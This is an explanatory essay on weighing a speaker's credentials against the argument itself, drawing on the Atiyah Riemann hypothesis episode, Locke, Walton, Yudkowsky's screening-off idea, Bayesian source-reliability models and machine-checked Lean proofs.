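# When a Speaker's Credentials Should Count in Expert Discussion

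## What does it mean to argue from a speaker's credentials?

When specialists disagree, they usually judge a claim by both its content and who makes it, whether that is a professor, a prize-winner, or someone unknown in the field. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century over whether considering the speaker is a sensible use of evidence or a way of avoiding the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. In 2015 the BBC reported that Opeyemi Enoch, a Nigerian academic, had proved it. In September 2018 Sir Michael Atiyah, winner of the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, two of the highest honours in mathematics, told an audience at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he had proved it. The mathematics blog The Aperiodical responded to Enoch's news with "no, he hasn't" and to Atiyah's with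 "well, let's see". In *Atiyah Riemann Hypothesis proof* (2018), the bloggers later asked why they had treated the two men so differently.

Some of their reasons concerned Enoch's conduct. He had gone to a news organisation before going to other mathematicians, had not published the proof openly, and had presented it at a conference they thought disreputable. But they also gave a reason unrelated to his conduct: they had never heard of him, and a claimed proof of a famous result is much more likely to be false when it comes from "anyone on the planet" than from a mathematics professor at a big university. Atiyah had his medals and a very long list of publications, and they waited to hear him even though they thought he had probably failed too.

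A *credential* is a public sign of competence conferred by others, such as a degree, a post, a prize or a publication record. *Expertise* is actual knowledge and skill in a field, which a credential indicates imperfectly. A *track record* is how often a person's past judgements on similar questions proved right. Atiyah's credentials were about as good as mathematics offers, but his expertise lay in differential geometry and algebraic topology. A reader commenting on John D. Cook's blog post *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* pointed out that Atiyah had done no earlier work in analytic number theory, the field to which the Riemann hypothesis belongs. His recent track record was poor. AMS's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) quotes John Baez, who recalled a 2016 paper on a famous problem in geometry, "full of big holes", and a twelve-page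 proof from 2017 of a theorem that usually takes 255 pages, which met with silence when Atiyah showed it to experts.

The *argument from external merit* is the inference that a claim deserves more or less weight because of the standing its speaker earned outside the discussion. This is not an established term. The bloggers made this inference when they gave Atiyah's claim more weight because of his medals and Enoch's less because of his obscurity. Enoch's choice of the BBC doesn't count as external, because it was part of how he handled the claim itself.

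### Believing, evaluating and giving a hearing

Credentials can be relevant to whether to believe a claim, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker deserves a hearing. People often shift between these questions, which can have different answers.

On the day of the lecture, Cook thought Atiyah's proof was probably wrong, simply because claimed proofs of big theorems usually are, but he still urged readers to give him a chance. Believing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is different from believing a speaker who claims to have proved it. The hypothesis is true. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step,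 and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Enoch and Atiyah were therefore right that the hypothesis is true, but neither had proved it.

Atiyah's argument could be judged without any mention of his medals. His write-up ran to five pages and cited three works, one of them an unpublished paper of his own. It relied on what he called the Todd function having certain properties, and many readers concluded that no function could have them. In a comment at The Aperiodical, the mathematician Timothy Gowers added that experienced mathematicians don't often make this sort of mistake. He contrasted it with a subtle error in a paper by Ed Nelson, which Nelson conceded as soon as someone pointed it out. Jimmy Bof, a reader of the AMS post, wrote that the proposer's CV is "an irrelevant social factor with respect to the validity of the proof". He was right about validity,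 but it doesn't follow that the CV is irrelevant to what a bystander should believe before anyone has checked the proof, or to whose proof a busy mathematician should choose to read.

That last matter is mostly one of scarce attention. Mathematicians receive handfuls of claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis and throw many of them away. Watkins, in *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*, repeats the joke that proving it is easier than getting someone to read your proof. Under the AMS post, Yaoming Shi, who had training in physics and chemistry, asked whether anyone would read the first five pages of the second section of his own proof. Nobody answered him there, whereas Atiyah got to present his proof in a lecture hall and drew reporters. But listening to a claim doesn't commit anyone to believing it, and most of the specialists who listened to Atiyah expected his proof to fail.

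### Locke on arguing from respect

How much a listener has to rely on a speaker's credentials depends on what else the speaker offers. A listener who hears a *bare assertion* has only the speaker's word, while an *assertion with reasons* also gives them something to examine. If they can follow every step, they may no longer need the credential (in probability terms, the reasons may "screen it off"). Atiyah's lecture fell between the two because it had the form of an argument, but listeners had to take his word where the detail ran out. The bloggers complained that it lacked even enough detail for someone to point to a step and call it wrong.

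The philosopher John Locke drew this contrast in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690). One man knows that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles because he has worked through the proof. Another hasn't, but accepts the result because a reputable mathematician affirms it. Locke calls the second man's state probable belief and doesn't criticize him for it. He treats testimony as one of two grounds of probability, and lists what to weigh in it: the number of witnesses, their integrity, skill and purpose, whether the account is consistent, and whether anyone contradicts it.

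Two chapters later Locke is much harsher. He describes four ways people win assent in argument and calls one of them *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the argument from modesty or respect. A speaker cites somebody whose "parts, learning, eminency, power" have earned them a reputation, and treats any disagreement as insolence. The listener gives way to avoid looking proud.

Locke objects that when a listener gives way, this shows only something about the listener. Someone who won't contradict a learned doctor out of respect would presumably have kept just as quiet had the doctor been wrong, so the silence is no evidence about the matter in dispute. Locke grants that modesty may dispose a person to receive the truth, but he holds that the truth itself has to come from proofs and from "light arising from the nature of things themselves". He rejects two of the other methods on similar grounds. An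 opponent's proof isn't good just because the listener can't offer a better one, and the opponent isn't right just because the listener has been shown to be in error. Locke thinks people learn only from the fourth method, which argues from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

Locke accepts a mathematician's word about triangles but dismisses the appeal to learned doctors. In *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, Goodwin (1997) offers a reading on which he is consistent. She sorts kinds of authority by what people call someone who fails to follow them. A soldier who ignores an order is disobedient, and a patient who ignores a prescription is imprudent. Someone who contradicts a person of high dignity is shameless, and Locke's vocabulary of pride, insolence and impudence belongs to that case. On this reading, Locke is criticizing deference out of shame, which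 is different from reliance on expertise.

The reading fits Locke's wording well, but it doesn't quite exempt experts from his criticism. Locke lists learning among the things that earn a person a reputation, and a listener can easily mistake one kind of authority for another. Goodwin's own example is a client who consults a lawyer or doctor, is too embarrassed to object, seems to agree, and then does something else.

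Something similar may have happened in 2018, when many news outlets reported that no mathematician would comment on Atiyah's proof. Thomas Dalton, a reader of The Aperiodical, thought that specialists who called the work interesting, or in need of a little more detail, were being polite to an old man, and that reporters mistook the politeness for real uncertainty about the proof. Someone replying under Cook's post took the same "conspicuous silence from experts" as a bad sign for the proof. People could read the silence either way, which is roughly the problem Locke had in mind.

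### Walton's scheme and its six questions

Most appeals to experts involve no shame at all. Somebody without the relevant training wants to know how far a specialist's word should carry them, and for this the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton worked out a template. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, gives its original form, which comes to this:

1. The source is an expert in some field.
2. The source asserts that a certain claim is true.
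3. The claim belongs to that field.
4. So it is plausible to accept the claim.

The inference is *defeasible*: it stands for the time being, and new information can overturn it. Walton pairs it with six critical questions. If someone raises one of them and nobody answers it adequately, the conclusion lapses; each good answer makes the argument stronger. Atiyah's announcement fares like this:

| Critical question | What the listener checks | Atiyah in September 2018 |
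|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the source as an expert? | Fields Medal, Abel Prize, long list of publications |
| Field | Is the source an expert in the field of this claim? | Doubtful: no earlier work in analytic number theory |
| Opinion | What exactly did the source assert? | That the hypothesis follows from his work on the Todd function |
| Trustworthiness | Is the source personally reliable? | Apparently sincere, but with two recent claims that had not convinced experts |
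| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Several doubted it in public before the lecture |
| Backup evidence | Does the assertion rest on evidence? | Five pages that leaned on an unpublished paper |

The medals settle the first question but help little with the other five. The scheme seems most useful for showing that even a superb credential is only a small part of the case for believing an expert.

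Walton also worked out who has to supply evidence when a critic raises a question. If a critic asks for the backup evidence, the argument fails unless its defender produces some. But a critic who doubts the expert's reliability, or suspects that other experts disagree, has to give grounds. Baez did so by citing the two earlier papers. As for the backup evidence, the longer manuscript leaked soon after the lecture, and Cook noted in an update that it didn't seem to hold up.

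For a listener who knows nothing about Enoch, the scheme's first premise is missing, so the argument doesn't support his claim. But that doesn't show he was wrong. The bloggers were confident he was wrong because of the way he had announced the proof and how often big claims from unknown people turn out to be false. They compared this to their confidence that a stranger isn't holding a winning lottery ticket.

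Walton's first question depends on what makes someone an expert, which is disputed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had defined an authority in a subject as someone who knows more propositions in it, or knows them better, than almost anybody else. Walton objected that, under this definition, if one of two experts knows more than the other, the second no longer counts as an expert. But the word "almost" seems to allow for both. His other objection, that counting propositions is an odd way to measure expertise, seems stronger.

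*Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) also points out how much a listener must already know to answer the six questions in practice. For example, a great topologist may be a newcomer to analytic number theory, but a reader has to know that the fields differ to see this, and few newspaper readers do. The template also rests on the assumption that an expert's word is evidence, which Mizrahi denies in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*.

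### When an appeal shuts a discussion down

Walton's questions are about the source. The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst looked instead at what a speaker does by citing a source. Their approach, *pragma-dialectics*, takes as its model a discussion in which two parties try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and treats a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules of such a discussion. The freedom rule, which *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) explains, bars either party from stopping the other from advancing or questioning a view. The burden-of-proof rule, which Oregon State University's *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments* quotes, requires anyone who advances a view to defend it when the other party asks.

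An appeal to authority can break such rules in several ways. A speaker who answers a request for reasons by citing a title has dodged the burden of proof. A speaker may also cite an authority when the argument needs a different kind of support, or mention a famous name only to impress. Pragma-dialecticians accept some appeals to authority, but they object to using one to end a discussion that should continue.

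People in an argument usually want both to settle the matter reasonably and to win it. Pragma-dialecticians call balancing these two aims *strategic manoeuvring*. A fallacy is strategic manoeuvring that has gone wrong, and it is easy to miss because, as van Eemeren warns in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, it can look very much like the sound kind.

A remark about credentials can be good evidence and still be a poor reply to an objection. In his post, Cook remarked that, as far as he knew, none of Atiyah's online critics had a Fields Medal or an Abel Prize. For a reader who had seen none of the mathematics, that was a fair reason not to side with the critics too quickly. Then the first commenter, Pablo Sebastian Armas, apologised for asking and said he couldn't see where the proof used any property of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. If someone had replied by citing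 the medals, they would have been just as good evidence as before, but they wouldn't have answered his question about a step in the proof. Instead, the person who replied conceded that a proof about the zeta function has to mention it somewhere, and admitted to not knowing where. That kept the discussion open, and within a few comments readers were questioning the Todd function itself.

A rule of ignoring credentials would throw away information when people have the least of it, before anyone has checked the work. A mathematician with a pile of claimed proofs would have no quick way to choose among them. Content can help sort some of them, but someone still has to read it. The Journal of Number Theory's *Common issues in proofs/disproofs of major conjectures* tells authors to state their main idea clearly and to explain why they have succeeded where so many others failed, which an unknown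 mathematician can do as well as a prizewinner.

The opposite worry is that reputation replaces scrutiny. The Heidelberg forum did not vet its laureates' talks, because it had never needed to, so Atiyah's proof reached the world's press from a prestigious stage and was discredited within days. His argument was at least weak enough that specialists rejected it almost at once. A reader of The Aperiodical who signed himself David asked how many subtler errors by eminent people had already gone unnoticed, if past success could distort judgement this much over an embarrassing failure.

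## If you can follow the argument, does it still matter who made it?

Once specialists had read Atiyah's proof and rejected it, his medals no longer counted in its favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a general explanation for this in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, now on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that a listener who fully understands an argument learns very little more from the standing of the person who made it.

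Yudkowsky imagines a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur gives it a 90% chance of being true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising claim about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. In a second example, David makes a surprising claim about physics and supports it with detailed reasons and references. Ernie supports a similar claim with an argument that takes several leaps of faith. Each says his argument is the best he could make to anyone. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

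The two pairs differ once Arthur learns more. Suppose he asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, the cases turn out equally good, and the references check out. Barry's advantage over Charles then nearly disappears. If Arthur instead asks David and Ernie for their credentials and finds that both are physicists, or both clowns, David's advantage over Ernie doesn't change. Arthur has little use for credentials once he knows the argument, but credentials alone don't remove his need to hear it.

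### Screening off

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary probability theory covers both authority and argument, so they don't need different rules. He explains how with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night shouldn't change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

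In the language of probability, the sprinkler *screens off* the night from the slipperiness. C screens off B from A when, once you know C, learning B no longer changes the probability of A. Yudkowsky draws the case of experts as the same kind of chain, with arrows that run from causes to effects:

Truth → Argument Goodness → Expert Belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts notice good arguments and change their minds. Someone who sees only that an expert believes a claim can reason back along both arrows: there is probably a good argument somewhere, so the claim is probably true. Someone who already knows how good the argument is has no need of the detour, and the chain gives

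P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the quality of the argument and the expert's belief. The right side leaves out the expert's belief, and the two are equal. The asymmetry between Barry and David comes from the order of the chain. The argument sits between the truth and the expert's belief, so once Arthur knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief gives him no more evidence about the claim. Knowing the expert's belief doesn't make the argument irrelevant in the same way, because the belief comes at the end of the chain.

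### A worked example

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A good argument for it exists with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert endorses 90% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much.)

Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true. Good arguments support 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones, so a listener who knows that the argument for a claim is good should believe it with probability 400/500, or 0.80. The expert then endorses 90% of these good arguments, 360 for true claims and 90 for false ones. The probability that an endorsed claim is true is 360/450, which is again 0.80. The share endorsed is the same for both groups because the expert can tell true claims from false ones only by the quality of the argument.

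If the listener hears from the expert first, the endorsement alone raises their confidence from 0.50 to 0.74. Learning that the argument is good then raises their confidence to 0.80, while learning that it is bad lowers it to 0.20, however strongly the expert endorsed the argument.

Real listeners don't know for certain whether an argument is good. They have their own opinion of it, which may be wrong. Take a listener who judges arguments with 70% accuracy. They approve of 350 of the 500 good arguments and also of 150 of the 500 bad ones. Of the 500 claims they end up accepting, 310 are true, which gives 0.62. The expert endorses 315 of the good arguments in this pile but only 15 of the bad ones. That leaves 330 claims, of which 255 are true, so the endorsement raises the probability to 0.77. Here is the same calculation for listeners of different ability:

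| Listener's accuracy | Listener finds the argument good | Expert endorses it too | Expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An expert's endorsement adds less as the listener's accuracy rises: 0.24 for someone who is guessing, 0.15 at 70% accuracy and about 0.03 at 95%. Full screening off happens only in the bottom row. The effect of an expert's rejection, shown in the last column, shrinks more slowly. A listener with 95% accuracy who likes an argument learns almost nothing when the expert likes it too, but should drop from 0.77 to 0.61 when the expert rejects it. A competent person can therefore reasonably give little weight to a professor's agreement and still want to know why a professor disagrees.

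The table assumes that the listener and the expert make mistakes independently. If the same trick fools both, the endorsement is worth less than these figures suggest. The table also assumes that the listener knows how reliable the expert is, an assumption that Bayesian models of source reliability do not make.

One reader of the essay objected that rearranging a few words would show just as plausibly that authority screens off argument. That doesn't work with the arrows where Yudkowsky put them, but the objection has some merit because a listener has only their own verdict on the argument. In the example, someone with 70% accuracy who has heard the endorsement is already at 0.74, and their own approval adds just 0.03. If the expert never misjudged an argument, the endorsement alone would take them to 0.80 and their own approval would add nothing. When two people judge the same argument,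 the better judge's verdict mostly screens off the other's. Arthur can ignore Barry's fame because the essay makes Arthur a good enough judge of geology. The philosopher Brian Weatherson discusses and rejects a related idea, that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it.

### What the argument leaves out

The chain also makes the expert's belief depend only on the argument. Another reader pointed out that "Argument Goodness" covers both the reasons that convinced the expert and the reasons the expert gives the listener, and that these are never quite the same. Often the second are a small part of the first. An expert may have reached a view from years of data and then picked one tidy argument to present. A listener who finds a flaw in that argument may not have learned much about whether the claim is true.

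Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty in his example by stipulating that David and Ernie give the best case they could give to anyone, including the support of any authorities they have relied on themselves. Atiyah's audience couldn't assume that, because his five pages relied on an unpublished paper. A listener could find the argument thin and still wonder whether a man with his record had the rest of it in that paper. His medals were some evidence that he did, but they stopped being relevant to that question when the longer manuscript leaked and people could read it.

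Experts may also know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence that exists, and that hearing the evidence someone did consider can't make up for what they missed. In the diagram, this adds a second path from truth to expert belief, which runs through the counterevidence instead of the argument, so knowing the argument doesn't block it.

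Even a listener who judges an argument perfectly can have good reason to ask whether an expert endorses it. Suppose serious counterevidence exists against 10% of true claims and 60% of false ones, whether or not the argument for them is good. The expert endorses a good argument 90% of the time if there is no such counterevidence, and 10% of the time if there is. Take 1,000 claims with good arguments, 800 true and 200 false. The expert endorses 656 of the true ones and 84 of the false ones, so an endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.80 to 0.89. A refusal lowers it to 0.55.

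How much a speaker's credentials still matter once you can follow the argument depends on the subject. A valid mathematical proof stays valid whatever other facts turn up. But most claims in medicine or history rest on a large body of observations, and an argument can be right about the ones it mentions and still omit others that matter. One reader of the essay gave the example of global warming, where so many observations bear on the question that someone who tries to check them all is less likely to get it right than someone who tries to work out which authority to trust.

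Some steps in an argument call for trained judgement. Yudkowsky says that it is very hard to reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that without such a reduction a listener may have to rely on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. In one reader's example, an experienced murder investigator and a newcomer can know exactly the same facts, but the investigator will still more often be right about what happened. When the newcomer is wrong, they have followed the whole argument but misjudged how strongly one of the facts supports the conclusion.

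For these reasons, Yudkowsky accepts that he should have slightly less credence than E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on Bayesian probability, when the two say exactly the same thing about that subject. Jaynes's fifty more years of experience should count for something. But Yudkowsky thinks the difference is small and a stronger argument easily outweighs it, and he mentions that he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". Algebra is a favourable case for his view, though, because anyone who knows the rules can check a line of it with very little trained judgement, so the listener's accuracy is close to the bottom row of the table.

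The essay says that Arthur has to know enough to understand the arguments, because otherwise they are "just impressive noises". This condition causes the most trouble in practice, because people are often bad at telling whether they know enough. Suppose a listener believes that their accuracy is 95% when it is really 70%. After approving of an argument, they give the claim a probability of 0.77, when it should be 0.62. Then an expert rejects the argument. The listener lowers their estimate only to 0.61 and still believes the claim, when the right figure is 0.32. So the listener who would benefit most from the expert's opinion gives it too little weight.

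The essay's readers also disagreed about how often its advice applies. One said that full technical cases, presented to people able to understand them, are rare outside a few technical fields, and that even there few people bother. The reply was that people still trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, so it is wiser in general to rely more on argument. Another reader couldn't see an overall bias in either direction. The calculation can't settle this, because the answer depends on how good people are at judging arguments and how good they think they are.

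### Arguments too persuasive to trust

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes being the listener in the top row of the table, whose opinion of an argument is no better than a coin toss. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a well-known work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Then he read the replies from Velikovsky's defenders, and those seemed obviously correct too. This went on for several more rounds.

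Reading other cranks got him out. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, the story of Noah's Flood couldn't preserve the memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since most of the theories had to be false but all had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to accept what archaeology professors say.

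That is an argument from external merit, which he makes because of what he has learned about his own judgement. He knows that he would misjudge arguments in a certain field, so he doesn't try to evaluate them, an attitude he calls *epistemic learned helplessness*. He reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, finding one convincing is no evidence either way, and he should keep the probability he started with. In the table, a listener with 50% accuracy likewise stays at 0.50 after approving of an argument and moves to 0.74 only when the expert endorses it.

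His method is useful in its own right. People usually can't measure how well they judge arguments, because they don't know which ones were good. But someone who finds six mutually incompatible theories convincing can know they have been wrong at least five times, even without knowing which theory, if any, is right.

The attitude he describes goes further than the reasoning behind it. He says he would agree that an unorthodox argument about the Bronze Age makes complete sense and then refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. If he gave the unorthodox theory a 2% chance before hearing the argument, he should still give it 2% afterwards, rather than zero.

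Alexander limits this attitude to carefully built arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reason. He compares himself in those fields to a high school dropout whom he could out-argue on almost any topic, and who does well to reject anything that sounds weird. A person's accuracy therefore depends partly on who they are listening to. Someone who has spent a lifetime polishing a bad argument may make it more convincing than an honest specialist makes a good one. With such a speaker, being convinced of a claim could even be slight evidence against it.

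Several people who replied to his post thought he had given up too soon. A commenter called celandine13 said it isn't that hard to form your own view. When she comes across a strange but interesting claim, she looks at Wikipedia and reads a scholarly paper, and if that doesn't settle it, she reads several more and asks experts she knows. She isn't a biologist, but she can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a theory needs five separate assumptions to hold. She had caught arithmetic errors in a popular author's fitness books without being a fitness expert. Another commenter, Chris Hallquist, had read long exchanges between creationists and their critics and found that it eventually became clear who was right. He added that believing a single argument without looking further also takes trust, because the listener relies on its author to have the facts right and to have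 left out nothing important.

Alexander answered that creationism is a special case. He was already so sure of evolution that he had never been at risk of taking creationist arguments seriously, and a community that includes real experts has written point-by-point replies to them. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory. When someone said that ideas should be tested against reality, he replied that the evidence usually leaves room to choose which conflicting studies to believe.

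Hallquist's point about trust seems right, and it applies to both sides, because a reader who rejects the professors and accepts Velikovsky is still relying on somebody's word. Celandine13 and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Her methods would plausibly move a careful reader from the top row of the table to the second or third, where an expert's opinion still makes a noticeable difference, and she does end by asking experts. She also avoids some subjects, including climate science, because she doesn't know fluid dynamics. Their real disagreement is about how easily a person can tell which row they are in. A commenter, mindstalk, said he knew people with science PhDs who sounded as confident and self-aware as she did but thought global warming was a hoax.

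If learned helplessness kept everyone from trusting their own reading against the professors, nobody would notice when the professors were wrong. Alexander saw this problem with *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, which he thought made a strong case against mainstream medical advice. He had no good way to decide whether it was another Velikovsky. He was glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments in this way. He thought they were more likely to become homeopaths, but were also the only people who could discover that something basic was wrong and make it well enough known for others to consider it.

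### When a machine checks the proof

Something close to the perfect judge in the bottom row exists for mathematical proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice a computer checks them.

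Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is of this kind. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in it. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They gave four grounds: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. None of these depends on Alpöge's career. If Enoch had released the same 17 million lines, the checking programs would also have accepted them, and nobody would have needed to know who he was.

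In the worked example, a false claim had a good argument behind it a fifth of the time. A false claim can't have a valid proof, so when the argument is a checked proof, that figure falls to zero and the probability that the claim is true rises to practically 1, no matter who does or doesn't endorse it. Checking can help eminent mathematicians as well as unknown ones. Peter Scholze, who has a Fields Medal, admitted to "some small lingering doubts" about a theorem of his own. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections and without fully understanding the proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

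They do have to trust the software. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trick exploited a mismatch between two ways of evaluating a piece of text. It didn't break the *kernel*, the small core program that checks proofs, and one of Lean's own commands revealed that the "proof" relied on an extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

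Kernels can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that there was a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore advise people to run a proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't also be in another. This is the independence assumption from the table, applied to programs instead of people. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results on the day of release: all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof.

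Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counted 290 results with code and found that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" on the cover would have assumed that the check covered the whole result.

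Sometimes the Lean code is correct but the written problem is wrong. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of a problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he wrote the problem down, and that without it the answer followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved the easier version. Nguyễn (2025) had opened a thread on the Lean forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and within the hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had replied that somebody who cared about Erdős's problems should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited.

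He was asking for a person with expertise, and named Tom Bloom as a suitable choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models on open conjectures, divides the work similarly. It uses a program to determine whether a proof is valid, but when the group had to produce its own formal statements of problems, Bloom read each one to check whether it matched the meaning of the original problem. A program can't determine that, because it depends on what mathematicians had in mind.

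Much less depends on expert judgement here than in an ordinary proof. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file so that anyone could compare it with what Alpöge had proved. Someone who knows both Lean and number theory can check that file without asking who wrote the rest. Everyone else has to trust the specialists who say the statement is right and the dozens of people who say the code ran when they compiled it. Locke's checklist for testimony works well enough for judging those reports.

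## How should an argument's strength and its source's reliability be combined?

Most listeners can follow some of an argument but have to take the rest on somebody's word. Suppose someone reads that fifty experiments on a new drug found no side effects. The reader can easily follow the reasoning, because a harmful drug would probably have hurt somebody in one of them, but has only the writer's word that the experiments took place and came out as described.

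Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how such a reader should combine the strength of the evidence with the reliability of its source. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for changing a belief in response to evidence. The reader has some initial belief in a hypothesis, called the *prior*. The reader then divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true by its probability if the hypothesis were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this *likelihood ratio* gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 4 turns even odds into four to one, a probability of 0.80.

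*Source reliability* is how closely a source's reports follow the truth. The model simplifies it to two possibilities, reliable and unreliable, and the listener has a probability for each. What the source reports depends both on whether the hypothesis (H) is true and on whether the source is reliable:

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

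The same sum with "H is false" in place of H gives the probability of hearing the report if H is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a single likelihood ratio that accounts for both the argument's strength and its source's reliability, so the listener doesn't need a separate rule for authority.

### Why source and content multiply

Suppose that seeing a piece of evidence directly would raise a listener's belief in a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.90. The listener instead hears about it from a source with a 0.6 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would give the same report half the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of the report is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.26 if it is false. The listener's belief rises to 0.74, moving 0.24 instead of 0.40, or six-tenths as far. If the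 source has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, belief moves nine-tenths as far, to 0.86.

The proportions are this neat only because the listener starts at 0.50 and the evidence is equally accurate whether the hypothesis is true or false. With other numbers, the source's reliability still scales the effect of the evidence, but less neatly. If reliability and strength were simply added, a trusted speaker would make every claim more believable by the same amount, whether a large trial or an anecdote supported it. In the model, irrelevant evidence has no effect even when a Nobel laureate presents it, nor does excellent evidence if the listener is sure that the source is making things up at random.

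### A ceiling on belief

Multiplying has a consequence that is easy to miss. Here is the same calculation for stronger and stronger evidence, always from a prior of 0.50:

| Belief if the listener saw the evidence | Reported by a source with a 0.6 chance of being reliable | Reported by a source with a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
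| 1 (certain) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, a reliable source is always right. The 0.6 source then makes the report with probability 0.80 if the hypothesis is true and 0.20 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. For the 0.9 source, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the ratio is 19. These are the highest ratios that a report from each source can reach. Once the reported evidence is very strong, almost all the remaining doubt is about the source, and a more impressive report doesn't reduce it, because someone who invents fifty experiments could as easily have invented five hundred.

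The ceiling disappears when the listener can check the evidence directly, because the evidence then screens off the source and the first column of the table applies. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that much real argument falls between this case and complete reliance on another person's word.

A second source also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such sources each have a 0.6 chance of being reliable and make the same report, their combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, which raises a listener's confidence in the report from 0.50 to 0.94. A single source with a 0.9 chance of being reliable would raise it only slightly more.

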